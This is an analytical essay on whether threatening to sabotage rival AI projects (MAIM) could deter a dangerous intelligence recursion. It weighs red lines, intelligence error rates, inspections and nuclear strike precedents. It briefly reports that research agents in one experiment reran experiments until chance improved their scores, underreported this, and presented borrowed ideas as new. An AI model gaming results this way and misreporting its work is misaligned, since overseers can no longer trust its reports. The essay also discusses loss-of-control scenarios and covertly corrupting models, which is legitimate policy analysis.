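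Spies could fill some of these gaps, but Arnold expects them to do so unevenly. At least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models, so Chinese intelligence has a lot to watch, but security at these labs is lax and an open society limits counterintelligence. American agencies can study the models that Chinese companies publish, but would find it much harder to infiltrate the companies. The United States would therefore be more likely to misjudge China than China would be to misjudge the United States. Either state might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced. Monitoring a lab requires much the same access as stealing from it, so the lab's government has good reason to keep out even spies who only want reassurance.

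### Where a red line could go

David Abecassis of MIRI drew up a checklist of conditions for deterrence, and the first three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to take the dangerous step without crossing the line, and the other state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

General-purpose models make the first of these hard to meet. A company that tries to build the best model for programming will probably also get one that is better at AI research, even if it doesn't intend to. A limit on dangerous research skills would therefore cover many new models built for ordinary commercial reasons. Developers can't easily avoid exceeding it either, because they don't know in advance how good a model will be. Abecassis gives the example of finding software vulnerabilities, where companies have been unable to predict how good their own next model will be.

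A model can improve a great deal after its main training. Developers may train it further on particular tasks or give it scaffolding, meaning software that lets it use tools and work through long assignments. Inspectors could correctly find a model harmless in March and face a dangerous system built on it in June, without any new data centre or giant training run that they could have noticed.

Gradual progress makes the other two conditions harder to meet. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The ratings are useful for following the trend, but they also show why a government would struggle to announce a red line. It would have to say which tasks mattered and what score was too high, then find out a foreign lab's scores. If a rival moved one task at a time from 3 to 4, no single step would seem to justify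 a war.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a fair test of whether a more precise threshold would help. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in the company's safety policy. Anthropic crosses it when capabilities are improving, or are expected by the company to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. The extra speed must also plausibly come from AI rather than more computing power.

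In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR then examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

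Anthropic and its invited reviewers disagreed about a numerical threshold that Anthropic had written itself, even though they had good access and none of them was deciding whether to attack anyone. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier Anthropic report's conclusions about automated research lacked adequate support, partly because they relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. A foreign intelligence service would be trying to answer the same question with stolen fragments of this evidence.

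### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good intelligence service will raise mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a rival has 100 large AI projects and 2 of them are destabilizing. The service catches 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. On average it will raise 1.8 true alarms and 9.8 false ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

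1.8 / (1.8 + 9.8) ≈ 16%

If an intelligence service wrongly flagged 10% of harmless projects, a government that sabotaged every flagged project would hit about five harmless ones for each dangerous one. Cutting that rate to 1% would leave about one false alarm, and about 65% of alarms would be true. Catching more of the dangerous projects would help much less. Even if the service always found both of them, only 17% of its alarms would be true at the 10% rate.

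These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the case for sabotage depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose again that a state's share of power would fall from half to a tenth after its rival's breakthrough. Suppose also that a destabilizing project is certain to succeed unless sabotage stops it, and that sabotage has an even chance of working. When 16% of alarms are true, sabotaging a flagged project is worthwhile only if the resulting harm to the state is less than about 3% of everything at stake. When 65% are true, the limit is about 13%.

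The service could also do better by narrowing its search. If it could rule out everything except 12 frontier labs, 2 of them dangerous, about 64% of its alarms would be correct at the original error rates. This is a good reason to count chips, even without a treaty that limits them. But the 10 harmless labs would look much more like the dangerous ones than ordinary data centres do, so the service would probably flag more than 10% of them by mistake.

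The service would also miss some dangerous projects. If it has a 90% chance of catching each of the two, there is a 19% chance that it misses at least one. It could miss fewer by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then raise more false alarms. Arnold expects fear to push governments toward acting on weaker evidence, because leaders may think they could survive the retaliation for a mistaken attack but not a rival's superintelligence.

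### Using threats to obtain inspections

Inspectors could reduce both kinds of error, but Abecassis considers it circular to threaten sabotage to get them in, because the threat's credibility depends on information the inspectors would provide. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that it will sabotage any destabilizing project unless China accepts inspections. Beijing has little reason to fear an attack on a secret project if Washington can't identify it, and if Washington can, it hardly needs the inspections.

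If Washington threatened something easier to find instead, anything Beijing disclosed under that pressure would need the closest scrutiny, Abecassis adds.

A government can have enough evidence to ask for an inspection without having enough to justify an attack. For example, an alarm that is right 16% of the time is far too unreliable to justify destroying a data centre, but it is a good reason to ask for a visit. Spies could choose the sites and inspectors could check them, so a mistake would lead only to an unnecessary inspection.

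The rival may refuse the visit, but a refusal is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. If owners of dangerous projects refused 90% of the time, and owners of harmless ones refused half the time to protect trade secrets, a refusal would raise the chance that a flagged project was dangerous from 16% to only about 25%. It would be a stronger sign if the rival also hardened the project, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but an innocent owner who had already suffered sabotage might do the same.

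### Whether recursion is a usable line

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics demand too much precision. They agree that threatening to sabotage a project once it reaches a vague threshold such as "AGI" would not work, but they think an intelligence recursion is specific enough. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one of MAIM's defenders says that a recursion would be both "discernible" and open to sabotage.

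Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with Abecassis about the time available. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion might be over before anyone could respond, which they interpret as days or weeks. They say most projections give it months to years. Arnold worries about an even faster "takeoff", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described as lasting minutes, hours or days. Months would help, but the rival could use only the time left after it had noticed the recursion and convinced its leaders. If a recursion took six months and the rival's intelligence service needed four to be sure, the government would have two months to try several steps of an escalation ladder and see whether the other side backed down.

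If recursion proves too late a trigger, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspection and verification to support earlier red lines. That is a sensible fallback, but it makes MAIM depend on access that states do not yet have.

They also defend ambiguity by pointing out that laws use words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly and still influence how people behave. But when two people disagree about what is reasonable, a court can settle the dispute, and both sides can study its earlier decisions. No court would decide whether a Chinese lab's research had become autonomous enough to justify sabotage. Ambiguity may still keep a cautious lab well away from that threshold, but it is less help to a nervous government trying to decide whether a lab has crossed it.

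### What the evidence from the labs shows

An Epoch AI experiment that tried to measure autonomous research directly suggests that nobody has started recursive self-improvement yet. In the experiment, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models had to invent a training technique and test it without human help. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to know about. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

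GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its technique slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 did not produce a useful improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short, so they had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result. Agents wrote papers on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both papers.

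A spy who stole the agents' reports without repeating the experiments would have overestimated how far automated research had advanced. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and mentioned this in their reports only in passing or not at all. They also presented borrowed ideas as new.

OpenAI's internal measurements show a more gradual change. According to OpenAI, the share of research tasks that agents could complete alone rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

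The amount of work that agents do is a poor measure of their independence. Help Net Security reports that by September, OpenAI's agents were logging 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, but people still set the priorities and agents rarely did high-level planning. A rival that intercepted the activity logs would see what looked like recursive self-improvement, and would have to understand the work quite well to see that people were still directing it.

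This gives some support to using recursion as a red line. Recursion has to be fully autonomous, so using AI to write code is at least not enough to cross the line. The available evidence indicates that even the leading American companies have not crossed it.

AI can greatly speed up research without doing it autonomously. METR estimated that about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Yet the company's staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and seldom made fully autonomous contributions.

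Cotra estimates how much AI would have to multiply researchers' labour to double the overall pace of AI progress. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power doesn't grow any faster, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra's rough guess is ten times, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The estimate is very uncertain, but it means AI could be multiplying researchers' work several times over while people remain formally in charge.

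A rival that fears a growing gap should care much more about the speed of research than about who directs it. A company could also claim that its research was not autonomous by keeping a few people to approve decisions they barely understood. Hendrycks and Khoja could broaden their threshold to include rapid acceleration, but that is harder to detect than a recursion and harder to distinguish from ordinary success.

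Mowshowitz notes that the outside experts at METR had not expected substantial acceleration of AI R&D, even though they study this question for a living. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the internal evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain about it. Stealing the documents would therefore not have been enough to establish how much AI R&D had accelerated.

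### Inspection, chip checks and outside evaluators

An inspector who could see everything in a lab would learn how dangerous its work was but also how to copy it. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that some of it could speed up other developers. A Chinese inspector would want to see that same evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but thought that publishing the details would give others a roadmap.

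Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI inspectors that would protect a project's secrets by reporting only a verdict. The AI system could then erase what it had seen, which a human inspector can't do. They call the idea speculative, and Arnold objects to building a deterrence regime on tools that may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

Both governments would also have to trust the inspector. China would worry that an American-built inspector might smuggle out secrets, and the United States would worry that China had shown it doctored code. Someone would still have to tell the inspector what counts as destabilizing, a question that Anthropic and METR found hard to answer even with a numerical threshold. The inspector would also need to report more honestly than the research agents that Owen and Bye tested.

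Inspectors can examine only the sites they know about, so states would also need to track chips. They can estimate a chip's location by timing signals between it and several landmarks at known positions. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a landmark within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it. Hendrycks and colleagues say the method could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to confirm the country. Tamper-evident cameras could then show that the chips stayed in their declared building.

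These checks would make it much harder to hide a large data centre, but they can't show what the chips are doing. The MAIM paper suggests that firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could restrict the chip to either training models or running them. That would partly separate research from customer services. But thousands of AI systems working as researchers could still design a successor on chips restricted to running models, even if they couldn't train it there. Beijing might also be reluctant to rely on firmware controls in American-designed chips, especially if the same controls could switch the chips off.

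Private evaluators offer the most practical form of inspection so far. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations. These evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

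This access is far better than anything a foreign government could expect, and it shows that a lab can admit outsiders and still function. But the companies invite the evaluators, who answer to no rival state. The government bodies that METR lists among its partners are American, British and European. Beijing cannot send the evaluators to a particular building or read what the companies remove, and it may doubt that the evaluators would report something that put American security at risk.

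Outside evaluators' public findings could alarm a rival as easily as reassure it, depending on which findings its leaders believed. A Chinese official who read METR's report would learn that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, that people still directed it, and that most of the best evidence was missing.

Some people in the industry want disclosure to go further. OpenAI says governments should require AI labs to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, so rivals would see the same figures as everyone else. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 1* that more than 1,290 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter in July asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

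Companies would also have to measure the same things. Google says in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon that the model has not reached the company's own thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research, according to FutureSearch (2026), but Anthropic's thresholds are different. Scott Bessent expects Washington and Beijing to exchange testing methods, which could give the two governments a common measure, though neither could yet apply it to the other country's unreleased models.

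## Whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it

No government is known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project to hold it back, so the best evidence on what such an attack would achieve comes from nuclear programmes. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) describes a dataset of every known strike on a nuclear facility since 1941, along with the known cases in which a government seriously considered a strike but did not carry one out. All but two of the strikes up to 2012 took place during a war. The exceptions were Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

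*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's progress toward a nuclear weapon. The peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the bombs missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came long before the target was close to a weapon, which is also when an attack is hardest to defend legally.

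Two peacetime raids are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is awkward for MAIM. Its defenders would tie their threats to an intelligence recursion, when a project may be only months from success.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The nuclear contest most like today's AI rivalry ended without an attack. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb and seriously considered using force to prevent it. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. American officials decided against all of them, partly because the military consequences looked too severe, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union considered attacking its nuclear facilities but also held back.

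Restraint of this kind may be unusual. Fuhrmann and Kreps found in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* that, in cases up to 2000, the prospect of retaliation did not generally deter attackers who felt gravely threatened. But almost all the states attacked had no nuclear weapons. The one exception in Fuhrmann's survey is Israel, whose Dimona plant Iraq targeted in 1991 with Scud missiles, none of which landed close. History is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if China attacked American facilities or the United States attacked Chinese ones.

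People on both sides cite the Osirak case. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* reports that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory in April 1979, damaging two reactor cores bound for Iraq. Iranian jets hit the site in September 1980 and did little harm. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. Israel had escalated to an air raid after covert sabotage failed to stop the project.

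Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the resulting delay at up to 15 years, while Reiter thinks there was hardly any. They disagree because measuring a delay requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and nobody knew how quickly the reactor could have made plutonium. Israel estimated 8 kilograms a year, France 4, Iraq 2 and the CIA 1. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken Iraq less than eight months by the Israeli estimate and five years by the CIA's.

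Those figures also depend on nobody noticing. Reiter calculates that Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times to get enough plutonium for one weapon, with French technicians on site every day. If the technicians had noticed, France would have cut off the fuel. A government could likewise overestimate a rival's AI project, then credit its sabotage with preventing a breakthrough that was never close.

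*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which reconstructs Iraq's nuclear programme from new Iraqi sources, found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes Reiter's figures for the expansion, from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

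Saddam Hussein already wanted a bomb before the raid. In December 1979, according to Reiter, he ordered his scientists to build one. But Iraqi scientists who spoke to Braut-Hegghammer described an effort that was then "both directionless and disorganized", as USC Dornsife recounts. The raid seems to have turned a vague ambition into an organised project.

A State Department assessment from August 1981, described in The Independent (2021), judged that Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor had set Iraq back temporarily and might have increased its interest in the bomb. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), an American intelligence assessment, called the setback significant but doubted that it had changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

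The delay may well have been enough anyway. Kenneth Pollack, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks Israel's 1981 raid kept Iraq from having a bomb in time for the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections kept it from ever getting one. If he is right, Israel was lucky, because nobody at the time of the raid was counting on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which led to the war.

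Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges at Natanz without an air raid. Abecassis of MIRI cites an estimate that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and its nuclear complex at Isfahan. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where its highly enriched uranium was. The two countries began attacking Iran again in February 2026, in a much wider war. Because that war had several aims, it is hard to say how much it delayed the nuclear programme, but the attackers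 evidently did not think the June strikes had been enough. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran, so they accept this precedent.

In both Iraq and Iran, the attacks made the nuclear programmes harder to observe. After 1981, Iraq let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins while working on uranium enrichment elsewhere, and when the inspectors returned after the Gulf War, they were shocked by what they found. An AI company whose data centre had been bombed would also have reason to hide the next one. A saboteur may therefore have much worse intelligence for its second attack than for its first.

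The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A country at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and may struggle to find foreign suppliers. Syria, which was relying on North Korean help, bulldozed what was left of its reactor and never rebuilt it. A country that has mastered the technology can replace what it lost more quickly, and has people at home with a stake in rebuilding. An attack may even persuade such a country to speed up its work.

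The American and Chinese AI industries are at the advanced end of this range. So if nuclear history is any guide, sabotage is least likely to stop the projects most central to MAIM.

### What an attack on an AI project would leave behind

Only some of the differences between AI projects and nuclear programmes help a saboteur. According to Fuhrmann and Kreps, past strikes on nuclear programmes sometimes worked because the target had concentrated its facilities in one place, the attacker knew where they were, and the target depended on foreign help that stopped afterwards.

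The defenders of MAIM are more convincing than their critics about finding the target, because a large data centre is much easier to find than a secret centrifuge hall. Their case that AI development is concentrated in a few places is weaker. Israel had to destroy only one main facility in Iraq and one in Syria, whereas the American AI industry has many companies and sites. A training run may depend on one site at a time, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could move it elsewhere and rebuild what they had lost.

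Foreign supply may matter most, because it largely determines how long a company would have to wait for new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. If they are right, striking data centres while blocking the supply of new chips could do lasting harm. France's refusal to help Iraq after 1981 gives their argument some support. But the United States and China both rely on a supply chain that runs through Taiwan, so either would damage its own AI industry by breaking it. China might accept that damage more readily, since American export controls already restrict its access to the best chips.

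Chips are also only part of a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and track its performance closely, so Abecassis expects them to notice interference, go back to the last good copy and lose only the work done since. Malware that attacked the hardware would have to spread through machines of different makes, run by different organisations, and someone could cut the power before it reached most of them. In tabletop exercises simulating a crisis between the United States and China, Abecassis reports, the two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides down but didn't stop them. Abecassis admits the sample is limited, but had yet to see even missile strikes halt AI development in an exercise.

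Delaney raises the possibility, not covered by the nuclear cases, that a saboteur could corrupt a model in a way its owner could not find, or simply claim to have done so. The owner might then finish the project on schedule but be afraid to use the model for anything military. A bare claim would be easy to dismiss, but a government that had already found one piece of tampering would have to take the next claim seriously. This kind of sabotage works without delaying the project, but it leaves a powerful and possibly faulty system in existence, so it would not reassure anyone worried about losing control of that system.

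No attack would destroy the research, because the people who know how to build the system would still have that knowledge, and much of it is already published. Over time this favours the builder. *Against racing to AGI* expects that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in spreading training across many sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. MAIM could then slow AI development but probably not halt it. An agreement to keep computing power centralised would keep MAIM effective for longer, but only among states that had already learned to cooperate.

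### How much time sabotage would buy

A rough calculation shows how the damage to a country's computing power might translate into delay. Suppose a project needs all the chips its owner has, and an attack destroys a fraction f of them. The owner can't replace the chips, but researchers keep improving their algorithms, so the computation needed for the same result falls by a factor of three each year (the estimate behind MIRI's draft treaty). The owner can resume once the remaining chips are enough, after a delay in years of

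ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln 3

If the attack destroyed 11% of the chips, about Stuxnet's success rate, it would delay the project by little more than a month. Destroying half would delay it by seven to eight months, and destroying 90% by about two years.

The real delay could be longer, because researchers would make slower progress without chips for their experiments, or shorter, because the owner would buy new chips or divert some from serving customers. If AI doubled the rate at which algorithms improve, so that the computation needed fell by a factor of nine each year, all these delays would be half as long. A state that waits for clear evidence of a recursion may therefore gain less time from the same amount of damage, unless the attack also stops the AI systems that are doing the research.

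The value of a few months' delay depends on which danger the saboteur fears. A country that is behind and fears domination mainly needs to catch up. Judging by published models, China was only about three months behind in early December, so a six-month delay to American projects could put it ahead. The United States would then have the same reason to sabotage China's project, and the two could keep slowing each other down, as the players did in Abecassis's exercises.

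If the saboteur fears that its rival will lose control of a superintelligence, overtaking the rival does not help. The delay is useful only if researchers use it to make the technology safer or governments use it to reach an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja have this in mind when they say MAIM needs to hold off superintelligence only for some years. Braut-Hegghammer takes a similar view of nuclear strikes in the policy brief, asking, "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" She thinks the long-term effects may be counterproductive unless the attacker also addresses the target's security concerns.

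This changes the earlier test of when sabotage pays, which treated a delay as a complete success. Let r be the chance that a successful delay leads to something lasting, such as an agreement. The test becomes

s × r × π × (q − q′) > cost of sabotage

If r is 1/3, the limit in the earlier example with a 90% chance of a breakthrough falls from 0.18 of everything at stake to 0.06.

A state could try to make up for short delays by attacking repeatedly. If each attack delayed a project by three months, one would have to succeed every three months to keep it from advancing. In the Second World War, the Allies came close to this with the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water to Germany's nuclear programme. A British commando raid in 1942 failed, bombing in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the heavy water in 1944. But the Allies were already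 at war with Germany and had the help of Norwegian resistance fighters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists whether repeated sabotage is viable as an open question, and notes that most historical examples come from wartime.

### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Iran's attack on Amazon's facilities in March 2026 gives some direct evidence of what happens when a data centre is hit. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March and that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, but *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that drones or missiles struck all three.

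The attacks forced the facilities offline. Kahn lists failures in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centres outside the conflict area. Both accounts date from the weeks after the attacks, and neither gives a time for full restoration. The attacks are therefore better evidence of how easily a data centre can be forced offline than of how long it stays offline.

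Iran's drone strikes on data centres support the MAIM paper's claim that they are easy targets. Iran is a much weaker military power than China or Russia, and it used fairly cheap drones. Kahn explains that data centres depend on exposed equipment outside the server halls, so an attacker can shut one down without hitting the computers. That makes sabotage easier, but if the chips are intact, the owner may be able to repair the building fairly soon or move the chips elsewhere.

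Companies can also limit the damage by following the advice to move elsewhere. A bank's software can run in another country at short notice, and RUSI notes that Ukraine expanded its digital public services while Russia was bombing it. Training a frontier model is harder to move, because it needs a huge number of closely connected chips and few sites have that many to spare. An attack might therefore delay a training run for much longer than it would interrupt a payment system. But Amazon's sites were serving customers, so the strikes don't show how quickly an AI company could resume a large training run after losing its main site.

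### Whether AI helps the leader or the laggard

Cyberattacks are on the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, and AI could help both attackers and defenders. Wildeford and Delaney note that large advances in AI-enabled attack or defence could change how easily one state can steal another's models. The same should be true of sabotage.

Good tools might get a saboteur into an AI lab's network, but the saboteur would still have to do damage that the developers couldn't undo by restoring a saved copy.

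Even so, better hacking tools could change who can carry out sabotage. MAIM's central case is a laggard holding back a leader, but in the two peacetime raids that Fuhrmann and Kreps counted, the stronger state attacked the weaker one. Fuhrmann observes that weak states often can't destroy an enemy's nuclear programme without help from allies. His example is Zambia, which had reason to fear a South African bomb in the 1970s but could have done little about it.

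A leader in AI will usually have the best hacking model first. It can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own labs before its rival has anything similar, and it can also use the model against the rival. Delaney expects a country with a large enough lead to interfere with its adversaries' AI development, which would widen the lead. The leader has the least need for sabotage as a defence, but sabotage may still help it stay ahead. Malfunction would then no longer be mutually assured, and the argument that MAIM preserves a balance of power would not apply.

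The laggard has some advantages too. If it is only a few months behind, it will soon have a model as good as the leader's current one. It might also steal the leader's model and use it to attack the lab that built it. Hacking a network with a finished model should need far less computing power than training a frontier model, so a chip shortage would probably hinder China less in sabotage than in the AI race itself. The attacker also needs only one way in, so the leader could fix hundreds of weaknesses and still be hacked through one it missed.

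The laggard's ability to sabotage the leader's project depends largely on how quickly defenders fix the vulnerabilities their models find. If they fix them within weeks, the leader's labs will be well protected by the time the laggard has an equivalent tool. If fixes take longer than the laggard needs to catch up, both sides stay exposed, as MAIM requires. By most accounts, American labs still have weak security, so for now the laggard has a chance of sabotaging them.

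A laggard that expects to lose the chance to sabotage the leader's project by cyberattack has a reason to act soon, perhaps before there is good evidence that the project is dangerous. If it waits until the leader's networks are too secure, it will have only physical attacks left. Missiles and drones do not require the best AI, and Iran's strikes in the Gulf show that a country far behind in AI can put a data centre out of action.

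## Whether the threat of sabotage restrains rivals or brings war closer

Sabotage that delays a rival by only a few months could still be worth threatening if the threat persuades the rival to hold back. The last four conditions on the deterrence checklist by David Abecassis of MIRI require the threat to be believable and the threatened harm great enough to sway the rival's leaders. But a threat that meets all four conditions could still make war more likely, because each side would have to worry about being attacked.

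### Whether a rival would believe the threat

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised several of the main objections in the month MAIM appeared. One, as Mazarr later summarised it, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

An attacker would need to hit many targets to cripple a rival's whole AI industry, but Hendrycks and Khoja tie their gravest threats to an intelligence recursion, which might depend on only a handful of data centres. The attacker would still have to know which ones, and the owner could move the work elsewhere, so the list of targets might grow as the crisis went on.

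Delaney lists what China might do to American AI projects. The mildest options are cyberattacks and hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. More severe ones are assassinating leading researchers and firing conventional missiles. The most severe is exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the United States. A few such explosions might set AI back by years, and American defences probably couldn't intercept every missile. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to use the severe measures than the mild ones, which makes the threat most likely to stop American AI development the least credible.

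Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim can also deter sabotage by hardening its defenses or threatening retaliation. An attacker that doubts it would succeed has trouble making a convincing threat. Delaney adds that the victim may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended, because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. China's leaders would have to weigh that risk, and Washington would know it. Washington might also discount Chinese warnings because, as Delaney notes, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

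If China started with small attacks and worked upward to show that it was serious, the early cyberattacks would be weak evidence that it would later fire missiles, because states hack each other all the time. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, observes that great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in certain contexts. If the same holds for AI, the United States could not keep Chinese hackers out of its labs altogether but might well deter them from destroying a data centre. MAIM's threats would then be most believable when they involved the least damaging attacks.

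A war over Taiwan could make the threat of sabotage more believable. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were fighting. But by then the threat would come too late to prevent that war.

### Whether a rival would have a reason to stop

Even a believable threat may fail if, as Rehman and colleagues objected, a builder loses its project either way. Let G be what the builder gains by finishing the project instead of abandoning it, m the chance that sabotage stops the project, and C the extra harm from being attacked compared with stopping voluntarily. The builder should carry on if

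(1 − m) × G > m × C

If C is zero, as the objection assumes, the builder should carry on as long as it has any chance of finishing. To stop the builder, C has to be at least as large as G if sabotage works half the time, but only a ninth as large if it works 90% of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja would say that C is well above zero, since a builder that stops early saves the cost of the project and of protecting it. That is true before construction begins, but by the time a company is ready to start a recursion, it has already paid for most of its data centres and the prize is much closer. The threat of losing the project is therefore weakest when MAIM's defenders most want it to work. A state could raise C again by threatening assets unrelated to AI, but that would also increase the danger of war.

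Lonergan distinguishes deterrence, which tries to preserve the status quo, from compellence, which tries to change what a rival is already doing. Threatening to sabotage a recursion that nobody has started is deterrence. Demanding that a lab stop automating research after a year of steady progress is compellence, which strategists usually consider harder because the rival has to back down visibly. When automation advances a little each month, a threat can shift from deterrence to compellence without anyone noticing.

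Lonergan also doubts that any threat would be enough if governments agreed that superintelligence would bring an enormous strategic advantage. A state might still influence its rival by threatening the energy supplies, data centres and chips needed for further progress. According to Mazarr, however, a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent the attack. In the formula, a builder that moves faster lowers m.

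The leaders who weigh these consequences may also not be the people who decide whether to slow down. Lonergan notes that the target of deterrence may be a private company whose interests differ from its government's. An American lab that slowed down could lose customers to an American competitor the next month, while the harm from a Chinese attack would fall mostly on the rest of the country. The US government could order all American labs to stop, but it would first have to take the threat seriously.

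The threat of sabotage can restrain rivals only if they have some agreement about what AI can do. *Against racing to AGI* says that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. A government that considers superintelligence a fantasy won't expect anyone to risk war over it, and might let its companies cross a rival's red line without realising how alarmed the rival was.

### How a builder might try to avoid sabotage

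A state that faces retaliation only if it attacks can stay safe by not attacking. If a rival might sabotage its AI project for being too capable, the state can stay safe by limiting the project, but it can also try to hide it, protect it from attack or finish it quickly.

Hiding a project makes mistakes more likely. *Against racing to AGI* gives the hypothetical example of a state that conceals its most advanced work. Its rival wrongly concludes that the state is training its best model in a particular data centre and fires missiles at it to uphold deterrence. Spreading the work over many sites creates a similar problem, since an attacker would have to hit more places to be confident of stopping it.

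A builder that has crossed the line also has a reason to hurry. Suppose saboteurs have a 10% chance each month of stopping a recursion once it has begun. They would stop a six-month recursion about 47% of the time, and a three-month one only 27%. Adding two months of safety tests to the six-month recursion would raise its chance of being stopped to 57%. The threat may well keep a cautious lab from starting a recursion, but if a lab starts anyway, each month it adds for safety gives saboteurs more time to stop it. This is a serious drawback for a policy meant partly to prevent loss of control.

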